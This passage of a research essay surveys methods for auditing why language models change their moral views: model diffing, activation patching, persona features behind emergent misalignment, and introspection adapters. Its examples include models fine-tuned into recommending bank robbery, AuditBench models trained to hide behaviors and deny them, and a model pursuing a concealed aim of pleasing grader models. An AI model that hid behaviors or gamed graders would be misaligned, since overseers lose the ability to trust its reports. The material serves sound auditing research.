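| | Localization | A particular place in the model where the change appears |
| | Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the change in behavior, not just any differences |
| Validity | Robustness | The same result with paraphrased prompts and new training seeds |
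| | Specificity | A placebo run, to rule out effects of training in general |
| Actionability | Causal verifiability | An intervention that could prove the explanation wrong |
| | Operability | A way to reverse the change without much other damage |
| Monitoring | Onset localization | The checkpoint at which the explanatory factor first appears |
| | Traceability | Links from each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
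| | Calibrated claims | A clear separation of correlations from causal findings |

Tracking a model's stances across checkpoints shows when its behavior changed, and onset localization shows when the internal change thought to explain it began. If the internal change began after the behavior changed, it cannot be the cause.

Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can still meet some of these requirements, including aligned measurement and calibrated claims. They cannot tell which layers a change occurred in, and they need the developer's help to get intermediate checkpoints or a placebo run.

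### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fault they planted in a model. The fault concerned medical safety, so their experiment is a template for auditing a moral revision, not an example of one. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on answers that played down symptoms and discouraged timely care, then counted how often it recommended urgent care in response to 93 prompts describing emergencies.

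| Model | Recommends urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Placebo, fine-tuned on correct advice | 36.6% |

The placebo model had the same training setup and subject matter, and differed only in the quality of the advice. Its rise of 7.5 percentage points was not statistically significant. Medical fine-tuning in general therefore did not cause the drop.

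To find where the change arose, the researchers compared the two models' activations layer by layer. The activations were similar in the early layers and differed most in layer 22 of 24. They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. Copying the original model's layer-22 activations into the fine-tuned model at every step of its answer raised urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, to 22.6 percent. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, to exactly the fine-tuned model's unpatched rate. Copying the original model's layer-3 activations instead did not raise the fine-tuned model's rate.

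These results show that the change is real and is carried by the activations, but they are weaker evidence that it is located in layer 22. The model has done most of its processing by layer 22, so the patch copies in the combined result of nearly all the original model's earlier layers. Patching the placebo model also moved its rate toward the original's, from 36.6 to 28.0 percent, although this fall was not significant. The safest conclusion is that most of the change arises somewhere between layers 3 and 22. In a larger Llama model, the researchers narrowed the range further by patching layer 13 of 32, which returned the safety of the answers almost to its original level.

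In a second experiment, the researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency and counted urgent-care recommendations again. The original Llama model recommended urgent care significantly more often with the added words, but the model fine-tuned on bad advice hardly responded to them. A placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant response either, which is a reason not to conclude that the bad advice caused the weaker response. The bad advice could still be the cause, because the estimate of the placebo model's response was so uncertain that the true response could have been as large as the original model's.

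### Tracing an answer to training examples

The researchers also looked for the training examples behind a particular bad answer, which told the user to relax and wait. They computed the direction in which training on this answer would move the adjustable weights (*g*₁), did the same for each example in the fine-tuning data (*g*₂), and ranked the examples by how closely the two directions agreed:

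similarity = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖)

A value of 1 means that training on the example pushes the weights in exactly the direction that makes the answer more likely. The top example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack. Its response attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and advised relaxing. Most of the other top ten examples also contained advice that would delay emergency care.

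For a moral revision, an auditor could check whether the highest-ranked examples contain the argument given in the revision log or only verdicts. A high rank does not prove that an example had any effect, so the auditor should retrain the model without the top examples and see whether the view still changes. Reading the examples would not help if the model had picked up the view from neutral-looking data, like the mathematics solutions in the survey experiments.

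Ciaperoni and colleagues collected these findings in a transition report, which lists the two models, the size of the shift, the evidence on its location and causes, and a possible remedy. Under open questions, they note that they examined no intermediate checkpoints and so do not know when the change began. The report would fit well into a revision log, but it has no entry for an argument that might justify the change.

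### Finding the features that changed

A layer's activations are hard to interpret directly because each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that breaks the activations down into more interpretable parts, called features. It learns to approximate the activations *h* as a sum

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the current text. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts in which it is strongest. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of *d* to its activations, or subtracting it, and see how its answers change.

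A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. It learns one list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature more:

*R* = ‖*d* before‖ / (‖*d* before‖ + ‖*d* after‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means only one of them does.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, so the crosscoder learns frequent features that both models share before it learns a small, rare difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves some features for differences between the models. It adds a penalty for failing to predict the gap between the two models' activations, and only the reserved features can help reduce that penalty.

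The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted changes. Two had learned false facts, one was hiding a secret word, one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice on a narrow topic. The method found features that affected the planted behavior in all ten models, while older crosscoders did so in four to six. When the researchers compared two identical models, *R* stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every reserved feature, so the method did not find differences where there were none.

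Of these cases, the false facts most resemble a premise in a moral argument. One was about baking, and steering the original model with its feature made the model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. If a moral revision rested on a new factual belief, a crosscoder might find that belief. The results were weakest for the liking for cats. Steering with the cat feature mostly made the original model talk more about animals in general, so preferences that spread through unrelated data may be hard to find this way.

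Model diffing can also find differences in values that nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, which matters because a new model often does not share its predecessor's design. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. In tests with artificial data, their method found more of the true differences than older methods did, but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this acceptable for safety auditing, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. It is a bigger problem for a reasons audit, because auditors could mistake a false alarm with a respectable label for the reason behind a revision.

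### A change of character

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it malicious in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is the best-studied case of broad moral change inside a model, and the cause seems to be a kind of character rather than an argument. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

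To find out why, they proceeded in four steps:

1. They measured 2.1 million features in the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct.
2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misconduct while its answers remained coherent.
4. They read the texts in which those ten features were strongest.

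The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misconduct. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to simulate many characters from its original training text. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, along with its other views. If this is right, the model came to recommend bank robbery without being shown any reason in favor of it. The prompts mostly tested advice and stated intentions rather than verdicts on dilemmas, but verdicts could change in the same way. Improvements could also happen this way. The stories about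 admirable AIs that Kutasov and colleagues used may have worked by strengthening a better character.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misconduct. Misconduct appeared when more of the examples were bad. An auditor who tracks such features might therefore notice a moral revision before the model's verdicts change. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case because they knew which behavior to look for and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

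Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They compared each harmful model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out the effects of subject matter. In a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on good advice, one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant raised misconduct to 62 percent, while fine-tuning on bad advice had raised it to 35 percent at most. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never had such an effect.

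Their results also show why steering alone cannot identify the cause of a change. In two of the four models, the feature that was best at producing misconduct could not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned versions. That feature could have caused the change, but apparently something else did. Swain's account of reasons had the same problem. Auditors should give more weight to whether suppressing a feature in the revised model restores the old verdict.

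The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents made the models incoherent but did not reliably make them malicious. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that an AI model wrote from the same documents had a clearer effect, producing up to 10 percent misconduct, while pairs based on random documents produced less. Both the content and the form of the training text seem to matter. The search shows what kind of text activates a feature, but it can't identify the text that created the feature, because the documents came from a public collection that only resembles the models' training data.

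### Moral reasoning inside models

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models as they worked through moral questions. Each examined models at a single point in training, so neither explains a revision. An auditor might want to apply their methods to checkpoints from before and after a revision.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied which ethical frameworks models use at each step of a four-step reasoning process. A separate AI scorer divided 100 points for each step among five frameworks, including Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The leading framework changed in 55 to 58 percent of transitions between steps, and fewer than one in five chains of reasoning kept the same leading framework throughout. These changes may be smaller than they sound, because the leading framework typically received only about 35 points.

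The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers used to read information from a model's activations. The probes predicted the mix of frameworks 17 to 22 percent better than a baseline that always predicted the average mix for that step. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and at layer 17 in Qwen, though many other layers were almost as good.

This shows that the activations contain information about ethical frameworks, but not that a framework determined the verdict. The probes used activations from the end of each step, after the model had written it, and the scorer had assigned the points from that same text. A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the model had just written about duties or consequences. Madur's experiment is another reason for caution, because the models in it often named a different ethical theory but kept the same verdict.

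Qwen and Llama were both slightly more accurate when they kept to one framework. Steering their activations toward consistency increased this advantage in Qwen from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, but turned Llama's 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point disadvantage. Only the steered models ran in compressed form, so compression may explain some of the difference. Huang and colleagues estimated that steering would reduce switching most at layers far from those where the probes worked best, so an auditor who finds where a model represents a moral concept may still not know where to intervene to change its verdict.

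Frequent switching between frameworks may still indicate that a model's view is less firm. When the researchers challenged 40 chains of reasoning with three kinds of persuasion, the judgment changed in 88.3 percent of cases where the chain switched often, compared with 68.3 percent where it kept to one framework.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which neurons, the individual units of the network, were most active on 54 moral prompts. Each neuron had an automatically generated description of what it responds to. One set of prompts varied how someone could divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, and the most active neurons often changed with the wording. A neuron described as "Override" ranked near the top when the person used a software override, and one described as "junction" did so when the person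 used a laser sensor.

About 5 percent of the active neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the type of prompt. These neurons ranked higher on trolley problems than on other moral questions, but much of this difference depended on a single neuron. When the researchers stopped counting it as ethics-related, the typical rank of the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron on trolley problems fell from third to sixth or seventh. On a prompt that asked the model to rank five moral values, the highest-ranked ethics-related neuron came 78th, even though the prompt was full of moral vocabulary.

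Some changes in wording were morally relevant, since diverting a trolley by bribing a bystander differs from pulling a lever. Knowledge of medicine or law may also be part of competent moral judgment, even if the neurons involved have no ethical label. For these two reasons, it would be a mistake to infer that the model ignores ethics and reacts to levers and lasers instead. Dasdan and colleagues accept both reasons and make no causal claims. They collected one response per prompt for each kind of measurement, did not intervene on any neuron, and could not separate activity during the prompt from activity during the response.

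### The gap between a mechanism and a reason

Even if model diffing worked perfectly and found the one feature whose change produced a moral revision, the auditor would not yet know whether the model made the revision for a reason. A feature is part of a causal process inside the model, whereas a reason is a relation between a consideration and the verdict it counts in favor of. If nobody relies on a promise any longer, that arguably counts in favor of permitting someone to break it, whether or not any model has a feature for reliance.

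Causal tests cannot establish whether the fact that led a model to its verdict is a moral reason for that verdict. One model might excuse broken promises when nobody relies on them, and another might excuse them when the person who relied on them is a foreigner. If each model had a single feature for the relevant fact, patching and steering could give equally clear results in both. The auditor would already have to know that reliance is a plausible moral reason and nationality is not. As with Taylor's cases of Joe and Pete, the auditor has to judge whether the step that led to the verdict was sound.

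A model's internals are relevant to its reasons. Any argument that changes a model's verdict must do so through some mechanism, so finding a mechanism does not debunk the argument. Internal evidence can help separate the effect of a passage's argument from that of its expert tone. If an auditor suppresses the model's representation of the tone and the verdict still changes, the tone was not needed. If the verdict no longer changes, the argument was probably not what moved the model.

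Dasdan and colleagues propose calling a model mechanistically aligned on a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its conclusions, regardless of the problem's wording. This criterion is a useful start, but it covers only a single model. To explain a revision, an auditor would have to show that the causal role of these features changed between two checkpoints.

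### Internal evidence for and against a reason

Take the argument that promises bind because other people rely on them. Suppose a model has become more willing to excuse broken promises, and that both checkpoints have a feature that is active when someone relies on a promise. The auditor asks about promises that nobody relies on, then switches the feature on artificially and asks again. Invented results might look like this:

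| Share of broken promises that the model calls permissible | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint, if the argument drove the change | Later checkpoint, if it became more lenient in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody relies on the promise | 35% | 75% | 62% |
| Nobody relies on it, but the feature is switched on | 33% | 39% | 60% |
| Someone relies on it | 33% | 36% | 61% |

In the earlier checkpoint, switching on the reliance feature lowers the rate at which the model excuses broken promises by only 2 points, so the model represented reliance but gave it little weight. If the argument drove the change, the same intervention lowers the rate by 36 points in the later checkpoint, because the model now treats reliance as what makes promises binding. If the model has only become more lenient, the effect is still 2 points, and the model also excuses breaking promises that someone is counting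 on.

The evidence that the model revised its verdicts for a reason would be stronger if the pattern held across different wordings and seeds and was absent from a placebo run. Undoing only the reliance feature's new influence should also restore most of the old verdicts without affecting unrelated ones. If, for example, the model resolved an inconsistency by coming to treat a teenager's messages like a spouse's, it should now use the same features in both cases, and suppressing those features should change both verdicts.

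A reason would be less credible if the change depended on a feature for a character, the user's approval or a grader's preferences. It would also be less credible if the reliance feature became active only after the verdict, while the model was writing its explanation, or if the placebo run produced the same internal changes without the argument. Finding no reliance feature would be weaker evidence against the reason, since the model may represent reliance across many features that a sparse autoencoder does not combine.

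None of the studies described here ran this test on a moral revision. The test would show only what the later verdict depends on, which is not always what caused the revision. Fine-tuning on bare verdicts could produce the same pattern if those verdicts excused exactly the promises that nobody relied on. The model would have learned the consideration from examples, without reading the argument logged as the reason. To tell whether the argument or the examples caused the revision, the auditor would need the training data and a run without the argument.

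## Models trained to describe how they were changed

Searching a model's activations for the source of a moral revision takes expertise, and the results still need interpretation. As a more direct approach, several research groups are training a small add-on module, called an introspection adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how fine-tuning changed it. Developers could attach the same adapter to each new version of a model and ask what changed. So far, models with these adapters have described changes mostly in habits and safety behavior, and none has explained why a moral view changed.

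### Teaching a model to report a change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. It works as follows:

1. They chose 4,760 topics, such as the NBA.
2. For each topic, they fine-tuned a separate copy of one model to bring up the topic whenever a message began with a secret code, and to answer normally otherwise.
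3. They paired every copy with the question "What topic were you trained on?" and the correct answer.
4. They attached one shared adapter to 4,660 of the copies and trained it to make each copy give its correct answer. Only the adapter's weights changed.
5. They attached the adapter to the remaining 100 copies, whose topics were new to it, and asked the same question.

If *W* stands for the original weights, *D*ᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made to copy *i*, and *A* for the adapter, training looks for the *A* that minimizes

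loss = − average of log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *q*, *W* + *D*ᵢ + *A*)

where *q* is the question and *y*ᵢ the correct answer for that copy. The question and the adapter are the same every time, so only *D*ᵢ can determine which topic the model names.

An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. One small Qwen model averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked almost as well when an invisible character replaced the secret code.

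Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on models that had each been trained on 100 stories about one invented news event. It recovered the headline behind the stories with an average score of 4.22. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Neither had learned to describe changes in general.

Another failure matters more for a reasons audit. When the researchers trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behavior by producing a version of it, whereas finding the code means working backward through whatever detects it. A moral consideration resembles the code in that it is a condition the verdict depends on. An adapter might therefore report that a model now excuses broken promises, but miss that it does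 so only when nobody relies on them. But such a condition may be easier to report than three random digits, because it has a meaning.

### Invented reports

An adapter that has learned to report changes may also report changes that never happened. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to reduce this problem. They used larger models and more varied behaviors, and built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, from harmless quirks to advice that downplays fire risks.

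After ordinary training, the researchers attached the adapter to models they had held back and had an AI judge score the resulting reports from 1 to 10. They paired reports scoring at least 7 with reports scoring at least two points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. They then used DPO to make the more accurate report in each pair more likely. This improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of behavior.

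The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were each given one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained further not to admit it. An AI investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With the adapter, the ten guesses included a correct one 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

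The adapter still often invents reports, and it tends to report behaviors from its training even on models that have none of them. The mix of training cases also affects what it reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with benign roles in the training mix, such as a safety-focused medical expert, the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. They suspect that the adapter had learned to expect good behavior. An adapter trained to report causes could similarly credit arguments too often just because most of its training cases involved arguments.

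One remedy is to include training cases in which the correct report is that nothing changed. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a whole model to describe other models' weight changes, and in a quarter of the training cases the change was either zero or random noise. When the model was given new changes without any hint about their subject, it produced at least one correct description in 100 attempts for only 2 percent of the new facts and 16 percent of the new behaviors.

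### Changes that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a change and then trained models to have it. In a revision loop, a moral view may change as a side effect of training on something else. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects on safety. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for various purposes, and gave them and the two original models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. An AI judge scored how far each response complied, from 1 to 5. The label for each category came from

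shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

A positive shift means the model became riskier. The researchers converted the shifts into five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier," and trained adapters to report them. They held back some of the models and four of the categories, including copyright and political persuasion.

They also designed a new adapter, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). A standard adapter computes its contribution at each layer from the layer's input. DAIA instead receives the output of the original weights and the contribution of fine-tuning as two separate inputs, so it can process the change directly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method correctly reported "safer," "unchanged" or "riskier," first for Qwen models and then for Gemma models:

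| Tested on | Always giving the most common training label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6 / 53.7 | 66.4 / 50.9 | 71.6 / 52.7 | 72.6 / 60.6 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7 / 45.0 | 64.8 / 64.7 | 62.1 / 60.9 | 66.9 / 61.2 |
| New models, new categories | 48.4 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 47.1 | 47.0 / 43.6 | 56.3 / 51.9 |

When both the model and the category were new, DAIA beat the constant answer by about 8 points on Qwen and by less than 1 point on Gemma. The probe was often about as accurate as the adapters, but it can't write a full report as an adapter can. The adapters' reports were more complete and accurate than those of fine-tuned models without an adapter, but they also got worse on new categories.

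Researchers could label moral revisions in the same way by replacing the harmful requests with moral dilemmas. But a developer who has the dilemmas can test both checkpoints on them and measure the revision directly, which is more reliable than asking an adapter. An adapter would be most useful for revisions on questions nobody thought to test, but Yoshida and colleagues found the weakest results there.

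### Getting more out of few training cases

Each training case for an adapter is a separate fine-tuned model, so producing cases takes a lot of compute. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that this limits how much an adapter can learn. Its adapter trained on 520 models and quickly memorized them. The adapter's performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 training steps, when it had seen each model around 18 times, and then declined slightly.

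Their solution, developed at Google DeepMind, is to average the weights of two fine-tuned models:

merged model = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

The merged model tends to show a mix of the two original models' behaviors. If one model mentions someone whose surname begins with M and the other compares everything to frozen lakes and motionless statues, the merged model should do both when λ is set to 0.5. A language model then writes a combined description to serve as the label. This gave Boëlle and colleagues 16,778 additional cases without further fine-tuning.

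They then asked each AuditBench model 50 questions and counted the answers that would help an auditor find the hidden behavior. Averaging raised the adapter's best rate of helpful answers by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15 to about 20 percent. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the gain was only 0.36 points. The 59 percent that Shenoy and colleagues reported is not comparable, because their investigator could combine many answers and make ten guesses.

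Averaging may be less suitable for labeling causes, because averaging a model changed by an argument with one changed by an imbalance in the data does not produce the same model as training on both. Only joint training would reproduce a case in which either cause would have been enough alone.

### Self-descriptions without an adapter

Some fine-tuned models describe themselves fairly accurately without an adapter. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned them again on correct answers. At each stage, they measured harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves, with both results on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1:

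| Average of the three models | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings fell along with the measured harmfulness, but by much more. The levels are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. Still, the two smaller models rated themselves as nearly harmless while their behavior had only partly recovered. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated the recovery.

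The same study gave the models a questionnaire about moral foundations such as care, loyalty and authority. After the models were trained on wrong trivia answers, their responses moved toward the opposite of their original outlook, then moved back after realignment. Their descriptions of their own moral outlook followed the same pattern. The results were less consistent for models trained on insecure code, and their questionnaire responses and self-descriptions sometimes conflicted.

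Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned in the same way they learned to misbehave. The persona features found in other misaligned models would explain this well, since a villain in a story usually talks like one. A model can accurately describe what it has become in this way without identifying the trivia answers as the cause.

### Labels for what changed, but not for why

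The training labels in these studies are topics, headlines, behaviors and measured shifts. An adapter trained on them could at best report what changed, for example that a model now disapproves of parents who secretly read a teenager's messages. The revision log should already contain this.

Such a report can describe a model's habits without explaining them. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues examined a model with 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, to get high scores from the models that grade answers in training. With the adapter attached, the model admitted to 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never mentioned the aim.

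The closest existing labels of what caused a model's answer identify influences in the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from the prompt, such as a user's suggestion, and sampled the model's answer four more times. If the model had originally given the suggested answer, they labeled it as relying on the suggestion when at most one of the four new answers matched the suggestion, and as not relying on it when at least three did. They discarded cases with exactly two matches. They then fine-tuned the model on its own responses, changing only a final line that states what the answer relied on.

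Training raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Training on shuffled labels left it at chance, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice with the format. In most of its remaining errors, the model failed to distinguish agreeing with a piece of information from depending on it. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at attributing its answers to other kinds of information.

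Explanations in the model's own words are harder to train. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited thousands of real prompts, measured which edits changed a model's behavior, and trained models on the results. The models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their behavior, even for new kinds of prompt. When they were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the behavior but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

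Karvonen and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data about the first, and it predicted the first model's behavior equally well. They therefore found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior. If this is also true of moral revisions, developers could train a separate model on the records of past revisions and learn as much from it as from the revised model.

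### How to build labels for causes

Researchers could build labels for causes by changing models' moral views in known ways and checking each cause with a matched training run. Suppose a model disapproves of secretly reading a teenager's messages in 30 percent of trials. Invented results might look like this:

| What the training contained | Disapproval afterward | Disapproval after matched runs | Label |
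|---|---|---|---|
| A sound argument and balanced verdicts | 60% | 31% without the argument | The argument |
| A surplus of disapproving verdicts | 61% | 31% with balanced verdicts | The surplus |
| A sound argument and a surplus | 63% | 61% without the argument, 60% with balanced verdicts | Either would have been enough |
| A flawed argument and a surplus | 61% | 61% without the argument, 31% with balanced verdicts | The surplus |

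The flawed argument is essential because without it, the adapter could succeed by detecting that a model has read an argument, even if the argument did not change the model's view. This would be the same mistake that Zhou and colleagues found, in which agreement is confused with dependence.

The adapter could take other shortcuts, such as guessing the cause from the size of the change if arguments usually caused larger changes than imbalances did. The researchers should match the sizes of the changes across causes and make each verdict equally common with every cause. They should also include models whose views did not change. For the final test, they should hold back whole moral questions and at least one kind of artifact. As a baseline, a separate model could guess the cause from the old and new verdicts alone. If the adapter did no better, it would only be giving plausible explanations.

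The number of training runs seems manageable. With 50 moral questions, four combinations of a sound argument and a surplus, and four random seeds for each, the researchers would need 800 runs, which is not many more than the 682 models that Shenoy and colleagues built. Testing the flawed arguments would require more runs.

It is less clear that the weights contain the answer. The label describes what would have happened in a different training run, but the adapter has only the weights from the actual one. If an argument and a surplus of verdicts led to almost the same weights, no adapter could tell which had produced them. The survey experiments by Liu and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because the weights of similarly neutral models evidently kept some trace of how they became neutral.

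### Why success might not carry over to a self-improving model

Planted changes are probably easier to detect than changes that arise in a revision loop. Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviors in narrowly fine-tuned models, and none improved predictions about ordinary behavior. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a conspicuous trace in a model's activations that is unrelated to the prompt, but a moral revision that builds up gradually from thousands of varied examples may not.

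A self-improving model may also change in ways that the adapter's training didn't cover. Adapters work with fine-tuned versions of one model, and a loop can move the weights further from that model with every round. Many loops use reinforcement learning, whereas the planted models mostly come from training on example answers. Boëlle and colleagues say that adapters still have trouble with this difference.

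The cause may also be missing from the adapter's training data. If a model picked up a moral view from another model's mathematics solutions, an adapter trained only on arguments and surpluses would probably report one of those. Researchers would notice the mistake in a model where they had planted the cause. In a self-improving model, they would need a placebo run to discover it, and the adapter was meant to make that run unnecessary.

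The reports might also become less reliable once developers act on them. Chen and colleagues showed that a reader can edit a model as well as describe it. They calculated which weights to remove so that the reader's description would better fit a target such as maintaining safety, and the edited model refused 64.1 percent of harmful requests, up from 57.9 percent. A revision loop that rewarded weight changes an adapter attributes to good arguments could similarly produce changes that fit that description, regardless of what caused them.

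If few revisions are caused by arguments, even a fairly accurate adapter would often be wrong when it attributes a revision to one. Suppose an argument caused one in five revisions, and an adapter attributes the revision to an argument in 80 percent of those cases and 30 percent of the others. Out of 100 revisions, it would do so correctly 16 times and wrongly 24 times, so only 40 percent of these attributions would be true. That is still twice the share of all revisions that an argument caused, so the attributions would be a reasonable guide to which arguments to test first with a placebo run.
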